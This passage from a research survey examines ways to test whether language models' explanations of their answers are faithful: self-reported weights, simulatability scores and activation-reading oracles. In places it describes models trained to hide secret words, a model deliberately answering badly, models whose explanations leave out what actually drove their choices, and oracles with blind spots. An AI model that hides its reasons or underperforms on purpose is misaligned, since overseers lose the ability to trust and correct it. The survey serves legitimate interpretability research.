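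The researchers knew the rule behind the labels, but a model could have been using a different one. They therefore also tested it on altered strings, for example with a word in capitals or with a space in the middle. They then used the three rules that each model had applied most accurately to ordinary strings:

| Model | Labelled altered strings correctly | Picked the right rule | Stated the right rule |
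|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

Guessing explains only part of the gap between picking the right rule and stating it. A model that could state 72% of the rules and guessed between two options for the rest would be right 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. GPT-4 scored 100%, so the options must have helped. The prompt still contained the labelled strings, so GPT-4 could check both rules against them, which is easier than thinking of the right rule.

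It also requires no knowledge of how the model labelled anything. Even when GPT-4 stated a rule in its own words, it may have worked the rule out from the examples, as a person would. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary for faithful explanation but does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

A low score is more informative. The researchers trained GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with more than 90% accuracy, including on altered strings, then asked it to state them, and it failed all 200 times. After further training on correct statements of the other rules, it still never succeeded on seven of the ten. In the two-option form, similar training brought it above 50% on nine of the ten. Someone who used only the two-option form would have concluded that the model could explain its rules to some extent, without learning that it could hardly ever state one.

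Free-text statements of the rule were again hard to score. The researchers used GPT-4 to grade them, and had to accept an unexpected rule if it matched the model's behaviour. The two-option form needed no judge, but a model whose rule was "any animal" rather than "lizard" could not have reported that rule.

### Reporting weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created a right answer by giving models preferences that the researchers had generated at random. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices by 100 imaginary agents. One was Macbeth shopping for a condo, who compared pairs of condos on five attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100, and Macbeth always chose the condo with the higher total:

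total = Σ weight × attribute value, with each attribute on a common scale

The models received 50 choices for each agent but never the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per agent and used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best account for a set of choices, to estimate the weights the model had learned. These correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

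In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice and report only its five weights. They averaged ten reports per agent, and these averages correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The models could not have succeeded by inferring the weights from their own choices, because those choices were in other conversations. They also could not have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

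With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the learned weights (0.54²), so any single reported weight may be far off. Training on the correct weights for half of the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, which account for about 55% of the variation.

This training also helped with 100 new agents whose preferences the researchers had not set. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because common sense could also explain it. The model might choose cheap cereal for Jean Valjean, the poor convict in *Les Misérables*, and also report a high weight on price, only because both fit the character.

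In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and found that accurate reports can appear long after the preferences. Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model already correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the preferences well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers could not explain the negative correlations.

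They also point out that an accurate report need not come from the process it describes, since a model could learn the choices and the matching description separately. To look for a shared cause, they trained 32 pairs of models, one accurate reporter and one inaccurate in each pair, and estimated which of the newly trained parts each model used for choosing and which for reporting. The overlap between the two sets of parts averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Some accurate models scored no higher than some inaccurate ones, so the test can't settle whether a particular model's report shares a cause with its choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports in the original experiment may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring of the decision.

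The prompt in these experiments allowed only five numbers as an answer, so a model that did not know its weights had to make them up. People do something similar. In surveys that Kalton and Schuman describe, 30% of respondents gave opinions on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, 10% or fewer did.

### Reasons that are not on the list

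Plunkett and colleagues knew that their five attributes were the right ones to ask about, because they had built the preferences from them. The clinic can't be sure that it is asking about the right findings. Suppose its model's diagnosis depends partly on which hospital sent the record, and the doctor asks for weights on pain, ST segment, cholesterol, sex and blood pressure. She then estimates the true weights of those five findings from the model's predictions, and they match the reported weights perfectly. The match would not reveal the hospital's influence, because the hospital appears in neither set of weights. Tests that edit whole concepts also start from a list, but they score free-text explanations, so a doctor who reads the replies might see the hospital mentioned.

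A fixed list makes repeated answers easier to compare, since it removes much of the variation that Pawar and colleagues found when models named client details in their own words. This would help a clinic check whether an update had changed how its model weighs cholesterol, but not discover that the model had started to rely on the hospital.

Salganik describes the *wiki survey*, which combines open and closed questions. People choose between pairs of ideas and can add their own, which others then vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office started one with 25 ideas for a greener city, and participants added 464 more, including 8 of the 10 that scored highest. The clinic could do something similar by collecting free explanations for a few hundred patients and adding any new reasons to its list before asking for weights. It should keep asking some open questions afterwards, since even Schuman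 and Presser's rewritten list left out 42% of the answers that people gave freely.

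## Using the explanation to predict the model's other answers

The clinic can also leave the model's prose as it is and test how well it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. The doctor has read the explanation for the 55-year-old man, which cited chest pain during exercise, a flat ST segment and high cholesterol. A colleague shows her the record of a similar man who has normal cholesterol and no pain during exercise, and asks what the model will answer. If she correctly predicts "no heart disease", the explanation may have taught her something about how the model decides. If doctors predict the model's answers no better with its explanations than without them, the explanations are useless for this purpose, even if they sound sensible.

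*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a model's answers, here with the help of its explanation. Measuring it avoids much of the difficulty of scoring free-text answers, because each prediction is either right or wrong, and nobody has to decide whether a reply cites the ST segment as a reason or only mentions it in passing.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Early studies showed the observer an input and its explanation and asked for the very prediction that the explanation was about. An explanation that begins "This man has heart disease because" makes that task trivial. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. Their observer was T5, a small language model standing in for a person, and it guessed each prediction three times: from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from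 the explanation alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as *leaking*. They then calculated

effect = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two effects.

One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", leaked the answer "exhaustion". The researchers estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leak on common-sense questions, and about 97% on a task of identifying how two sentences are related. They don't consider leaking a fault, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. But adjusting for leaking changes the results a great deal. On the sentence pairs, T5 correctly guessed 93.7% of one system's predictions when given that system's explanations,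 yet the adjusted score was −15.8 percentage points, because the few explanations that did not leak tended to mislead T5.

The equal weighting also makes the score fragile. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the score, so each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations, but the ratings did not track the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, which is another reason not to substitute ratings for this kind of test.

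### Asking about a different case

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, largely avoided leakage by asking about inputs that the explanation was not written for. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation was reasonable, but it led readers to expect a yes to both questions.

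For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. On a set of general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, people then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each, and the researchers dropped the roughly 40% of questions where it did not. They scored the explanations in two ways:

- *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer that its explanation implied.
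- *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation that settles a wide variety of questions scores higher.

GPT-4's precision was 81% to 84%, depending on whether it explained before or after answering, and GPT-3.5's was about 77%. The measure could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when models had to argue for the answer they had not chosen. But precision barely correlated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

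A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, because someone might have predicted many of the answers without reading the explanation. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions made with and without explanations. It used yes-or-no questions without an agreed right answer, on 12 topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the tested model's answers, either with or without explanations, and predicted how likely the model was to answer yes to a new question. GPT-4 never saw an explanation for the new question, which could have given away the answer.

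None of the four kinds of explanation tested consistently helped predict the models' other answers. Without explanations, the prediction error (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is perfect) averaged 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With the models' own written explanations, it averaged 0.10 for both. Nearly all the increase for the second model came from one topic, where the error rose from 0.12 to 0.27.

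GPT-4, which made the predictions, was able to use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the tested model with a simple formula, a rough description of the formula cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. The weak point was therefore probably the models' explanations. But the result is limited evidence about current models, because the tested models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 had already learned a lot about them from the ten example answers.

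### Normalized simulatability gain

In February 2026, Mayne and colleagues published a much larger test with recent models. It has four steps:

1. The *reference model*, whose explanations are being tested, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related case that differs from the first in one or two details.
3. A *predictor model* sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the related case, and predicts the reference model's answer to the related case. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it.
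4. The reference model answers the related case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The researchers average the results over many pairs of cases and several predictor models, and calculate two scores:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalized simulatability gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose predictors are right about the clinic's model 70% of the time without its explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. Without explanations they are wrong 30% of the time, so the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations reduce errors by 30%. This is a net reduction, so in 100 cases the explanations might correct 9 predictions and make none wrong, or correct 15 and make 6 wrong that would have been right.

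Normalizing the gain allows a fairer comparison between models that are easy and hard to predict, but the score becomes unstable when there are few errors left to remove. If accuracy without explanations is already 97%, a drop of one percentage point gives a normalized gain of −0.33.

The related cases came from real data wherever possible. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records about people, such as patients and employees. The researchers grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and paired records that differed in at most two features. The seventh consisted of generated dilemmas for self-driving cars. Using real records avoids the odd combinations that can result from editing one fact at a time, such as an executive who earns less than $3,000 a month. It also allows two facts to change together, which can reveal whether an explanation describes how the facts interact.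 The test should keep working as models improve, unlike tests that rely on planted hints.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 reference models with five predictors on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. These are some of the results:

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
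|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 7.4 | 24.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |

Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same gain, but Opus scores higher after normalization because its answers were easier to predict in the first place. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has the highest score. Scores rise steadily with size within the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models show no such trend.

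For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave predictors the reasoning that the model had written before its reply. The reasoning helped less than the explanation, perhaps because it was more than five times as long. So a doctor who wants to predict such a model's answers may do better to ask it "why?" than to read its reasoning.

Some of the gain comes because predictors expect the answer to change too often, and the explanations reduce this error. When a reference model gave the same answer to both cases, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly expected a different answer 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Mayne and colleagues treat this as a real benefit, and a reader does learn something from finding out that a detail doesn't matter. But this predictor's overall accuracy rose by only 10.9 points. If the reference models kept their answers in more than about 63%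 of the pairs (10.9 / 17.2), the drop in this error would account for the whole rise. In that case, a standard reminder that small changes rarely alter the answer might have helped nearly as much as the explanations.

### What the average hides

The normalized gain ranged from 6.0% on the driving dilemmas dataset to 42.8% on the diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B scored 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, where its explanations made the predictors less accurate. Its overall score would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for ethical questions.

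In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the reference model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation (15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash). Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but their definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, so some of the explanations may only have failed to help.

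A clear example is GPT-5.2's response to a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, and had explained the first by citing a principle against actively causing harm. Both models chose the outcome in which the men died in both versions, so gender predicts their choices better than the principles they stated. However, each model answered each version only once, and either could have switched by chance if it was almost equally likely to choose either option.

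Across the income cases, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant facts, and were not generally hiding social bias. This is also an average, and the same dataset includes Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation that left out race and marital status.

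An explanation may be less useful for predicting a model's other answers when the model reports low confidence. The researchers had the reference models state their confidence in each answer, and the gain from the explanation was 11.9 points when confidence was high and 4.5 when it was low. The pattern held for the commercial models, but results were mixed for the smaller open ones, and models rarely reported low confidence.

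Inconsistent answers also limit the score. If a model answers "heart disease" in eight out of ten runs on the same record, nobody can expect to predict a single run with more than 80% accuracy, however good the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues asked two reference models the same questions many times and worked out the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the more common answer:

| Reference model | Normalized gain | Highest possible | Share of the possible gain |
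|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The two models have almost the same normalized gain, but Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of the possible gain. Inconsistency accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. The rest could come from poor explanations or from predictors that used them badly.

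An explanation could describe the answer as a toss-up. In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily". The main test compares single answers, so such a description earns no credit even if it is accurate.

### Can a model explain itself at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that these replies are not explanations of the model. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the program runs again and predicts more text, one token at a time. An explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, the model's learned numbers or its internal activity. If the model can't consult that information while it writes, it can't report it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't solve this, because the model still produces both by predicting text.

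Sarkar calls such texts *exoplanations* because they are outside the process they supposedly describe. He illustrates the harm they can do with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing invented court cases. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real and was in legal databases.

He does think exoplanations can be useful as arguments that help people think about an answer. He suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then give arguments for and against its answer. The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives this some support, since people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers.

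Sarkar is right that fluent text about a decision need not come from a record of how the model made it. But his conclusion assumes that the model has no access to useful information about itself, which is open to doubt. When a language model continues a conversation, it uses internal states it computed for the earlier text. It may also have learned general facts about its own tendencies, as GPT-4o apparently had when it reported the weights behind its condo choices. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model uses any of this information when it explains an answer.

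Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a reference model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. If any sensible explanation of that answer were equally useful, the predictors should do just as well after the swap.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior post given her age and education. In the related case, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer in the related case when they read that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they read the other model's.

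Over the whole test, using the three strongest models in each family and no predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation, the effect was much smaller:

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
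| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Mayne and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.)

In every family, models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Sarkar's argument, under which a model's explanation of its answer is no more informative about that model than anyone else's would be. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The table gives the differences in points of normalized gain. Because predictors were wrong in only about 28% of cases without explanations, these differences amount to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct predictions per hundred.

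The advantage also doesn't show that the models observed their own decisions. In some runs the explanation came before the answer and may have helped to produce it. A model that writes similar reasons each time and then follows them would be easier to predict from its own text, even if it couldn't observe its decisions. Models with hidden reasoning could also have copied their explanations from it. Copying can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models have no hidden reasoning, and GPT-5.2 still had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 13.2).

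The comparison also set a low bar for self-explanations, because the other models had explained their own answers and had no information about how the reference model answered other questions. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior", but the swap can't establish that. To test it, they would need an outside explainer that had studied hundreds of the reference model's answers. If the model's own explanations still led to better predictions, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

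### Who predicts, and which cases

The predictors in this test were all language models, and the doctor may benefit less than they did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as predictors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 explained their answers to general-knowledge questions, and two judge models predicted how those three would answer follow-up questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1.

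These gains are larger than Mayne and colleagues found, partly because the study let the judges decline to guess and counted each refusal as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, the explanations mainly made the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer more often. It guessed on 56.6% of questions without an explanation and on 91.4% with one. Its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If it had tossed a coin instead of refusing, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, and the gain would have been half as large.

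Hong and Roth did not let people refuse to make a prediction. Their 28 volunteers were students, most of them frequent chatbot users. They predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This combination is worrying for a clinic, because doctors who feel much surer of what the model will do may check it less.

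The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion the volunteers could apply to the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not covered, they had to guess. A persuasive detail could also mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

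Using models as predictors in place of these readers is questionable. In the same study, a judge model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found GPT-4 to be a better substitute, agreeing with people almost as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.49 and 0.50). But their task was narrower, because it involved judging what an explanation logically implied, which leaves less room for different hunches about the model.

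The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. Across Mayne and colleagues' reference models, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The normalized gains are 34% and 23%, so normalizing does not remove the difference. The predictors' rankings of which models had the more helpful explanations largely agreed, with a concordance of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Normalized gain is therefore more useful for ranking models under the same predictors than for describing a fixed property of one model.

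The choice of related cases matters at least as much, and in Hong and Roth's study it affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, volunteers were right about 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word, such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when it introduced a new premise, for example by asking whether Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher.

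If a new case is too different from the original, predicting the model's answer can require information that the explanation doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues take an example from the 2023 study, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what the model believes about dollar bills. In their data, the normalized gain fell as the cases differed in more features. It was also much lower, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, on BBQ, the loaded questions about two people that Matton and colleagues had used.

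An influence that is the same in every related case can't affect the score. If all the cases come from one hospital, the clinic's model can rely on the hospital and leave it out of every explanation without lowering its score. The clinic should choose cases that differ in the ways it worries about, and report the results for each kind of difference separately.

All of these tests also need answers that are easy to compare. If the clinic's model wrote a discharge letter instead of choosing between two diagnoses, the doctor could not predict it word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the opening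 ceremony, but not how the summary will be worded.

Chen and colleagues suggested showing the observer the model's real output among several fakes and asking which one fits the explanation. For the discharge letter, if the model had explained that it always puts medication changes first, each fake would have to break that rule by putting them somewhere else. Whoever writes the fakes must then decide what the explanation implies about a letter, which brings back the problem of interpreting prose. Mayne and colleagues still describe extending the method to free-text answers as an open problem.

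## Putting open questions to a model's internal activations

The measures so far all score text the clinic's model wrote. If the clinic runs an open model on its own computers, it can also examine the numbers the model computes while processing the man's record. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents its state at each position in the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*. People can't read these lists directly, so researchers train a *verbalizer*, a second language model that takes activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in words. The doctor can ask the verbalizer which findings the clinic's model is treating as signs of heart disease, instead of asking the clinic's model why it answered "heart disease".

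The verbalizer writes the reply, so the model under study, called the *target model*, can't directly leave out a reason that would look bad. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so its reply can be plausible without being faithful, and someone still has to score the free text.

### Training a verbalizer

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built a set of questions with known answers about a model's activations. They gave a target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved its activations during the conversation. Because they knew the instruction, they knew the right answer to questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers, 16,732 items in all. The verbalizer was a copy of the target model. The researchers inserted the target's layer 15 activations at the start of the verbalizer's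 processing, where it would normally receive words, and trained it to give the known answers.

Earlier verbalizers were ordinary models that had never received activations as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, says LatentQA fixed this by training the verbalizer to read activations. It also says one weakness of LatentQA is that this skill may not carry over to new kinds of activations and questions.

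In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make the skill more general. Their verbalizer, which they call an *oracle*, receives a prompt with one placeholder for each activation, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Does this patient have pain on exertion?" Early in its processing, they add the target's activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders:

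new activation = oracle's activation + length of oracle's activation × (target's activation / length of target's activation)

The length of an activation is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The formula keeps the direction of the target's activation but rescales it to the length of the activation already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers without further adjustment.

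They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions, from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- passages in which the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives

The training was cheap. For Qwen3-8B, it took ten hours on one specialised processor.

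### Known answers and rubrics

Replies are easiest to score when the question has a known answer. In one test, Pan and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. In another, where the target model had a hidden persona, they used GPT-4 to pick which persona the reply described.

Karvonen and colleagues used a harder test based on the game Taboo. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had to name the word using the model's activations on prompts that did not contain it. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining the model's internals.

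The oracle did much better in this comparison, but the 21% figure depends on the test setup. The researchers wrote two versions of the question and reported the one that had done better on separate validation prompts. They also found that giving the oracle one activation instead of the whole sequence could improve the result. On one of their three tests of secret-keeping models, the best text-only method beat the oracle.

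Other studies score the same game differently, so a percentage for "recovering the secret word" means little without the scoring rule. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have a judge model read the verbalizer's text and guess three words, and count a success if any of them is right. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, report exact matches alongside a looser score that also accepts close associations. One group of oracles scored 35% on exact matches and 51% on the looser measure.

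Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test that required a rubric for scoring. They trained six models on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training, and asked it to describe the text. A second language model read the oracle's reply and wrote a hypothesis about what the training had changed. The hypotheses averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as those based on an earlier tool.

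A score of 2 meant that the hypothesis identified the training subject, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned or that something was wrong with it. But the ordinary chat in the training data had kept five of the six models well behaved outside their subject. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could have scored above 2 on these models. If not, an average of 40% of the maximum score was close to the best achievable result.

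### Reading the activations or answering from the text

Suppose the doctor asks the verbalizer which findings the clinic's model is treating as signs of heart disease, and it answers "exertional chest pain and a flat ST segment". The verbalizer may have detected that the model relies on these findings. Or it may have extracted the record's contents from the activations and answered from its own medical knowledge, in which case it would give the same answer even if the model had used only the man's age and sex.

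Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that a common benchmark can't tell these possibilities apart. The target reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. For comparison, the researchers showed the text itself to an ordinary copy of the same model, with no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

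| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained verbalizer, given activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA, given activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer never saw the text, so it must have gotten some information from the activations. But it needed to recover only "United States" from them, and could have supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge. To check that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 0.64.

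They then designed a test that a verbalizer could pass only by reading the target's knowledge. They trained a target on biographies of people who do not exist, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and gave it text about these people. The verbalizer had never seen the biographies. In one version, the attributes fitted the names, so a verbalizer that recovered the name "Maria Silva" could sensibly guess the country. The LatentQA verbalizer got 72% of the countries right. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3%. When both the people and the attributes were invented, it got every question wrong.

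In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people. A faithful verbalizer should have had no facts to report from the target, but its answers matched the invented facts on between 12% and 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these matches were probably lucky guesses. Whether guessed or remembered, the answers attributed to the target facts it had never learned.

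The zero scores are less conclusive than they look, because a model may know a person's favourite food without representing it while reading only the person's name. In that case, no verbalizer could find the food in those activations. In a related version of the test, even a simple classifier trained on the target's activations got only about 25% right.

An earlier version of this study was available when Karvonen and colleagues wrote theirs, and they built their own set of imaginary people to test the objection. On open models with shuffled attributes, an untrained model got about 5% right and their fully trained oracles got about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle got 35%. These results and those on the secret words, which also appear nowhere in the prompt, are evidence that oracles can read some of a target's knowledge. This evidence doesn't help the doctor much with any single reply,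 because most of the oracle's answers about the imaginary people were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they had not trained it to express uncertainty.

### Blind spots and leading questions

One might expect an oracle to read a specialised model better after training on that model's own activations. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf", and then trained separate oracles on these copies. They compared how often three kinds of oracle named the hidden word:

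| Oracle trained on | Exact word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that were trained only on the game and gave hints when asked. For models trained to refuse such requests, all the oracles did worse and their scores were closer together. The 94% is also not comparable with Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, because their secret-keeping models were trained mostly on ordinary chat and the activations came from different parts of the conversation.

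The oracles with the blind spot still contained the information, since a simple classifier could identify the hidden word from their internal activations. When the researchers removed the effects of training from a group of middle layers, the oracles became more likely to name the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still find "moon", and an oracle trained on the "moon" model could find "leaf".

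A likely reason is that all the oracles learned from the same questions and answers, which had nothing to do with the hidden words. For the oracle trained on the "leaf" model, every example contained a trace of "leaf" that never helped with the answer, so the oracle probably learned to ignore it. The experiment covers only one base model and five words, but the clinic should still consider this risk. If it adapted its model to one hospital's records and then trained an oracle on that model, the oracle might learn to ignore traces of that hospital.

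The wording of the question can also influence the reply. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar oracles at Anthropic and found that simple rewording changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. On a test of why a model had deliberately answered badly, one wording asked for the reason and another asked whether the model had done so "out of ethical concern". The second wording suggests an answer, which an oracle can use to reply convincingly even if it has extracted nothing from the activations.

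### Rebuilding the activation from a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal, published in May 2026, is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which avoids leading questions because it doesn't use questions at all. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. A *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers. If the description contains a lot of information about the activation, the reconstruction should be close.

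This gives the description a score without a human reader, a judge model or a known answer. The training loss is the average squared distance between each activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from guessing the average activation *h̄* every time. The *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) is

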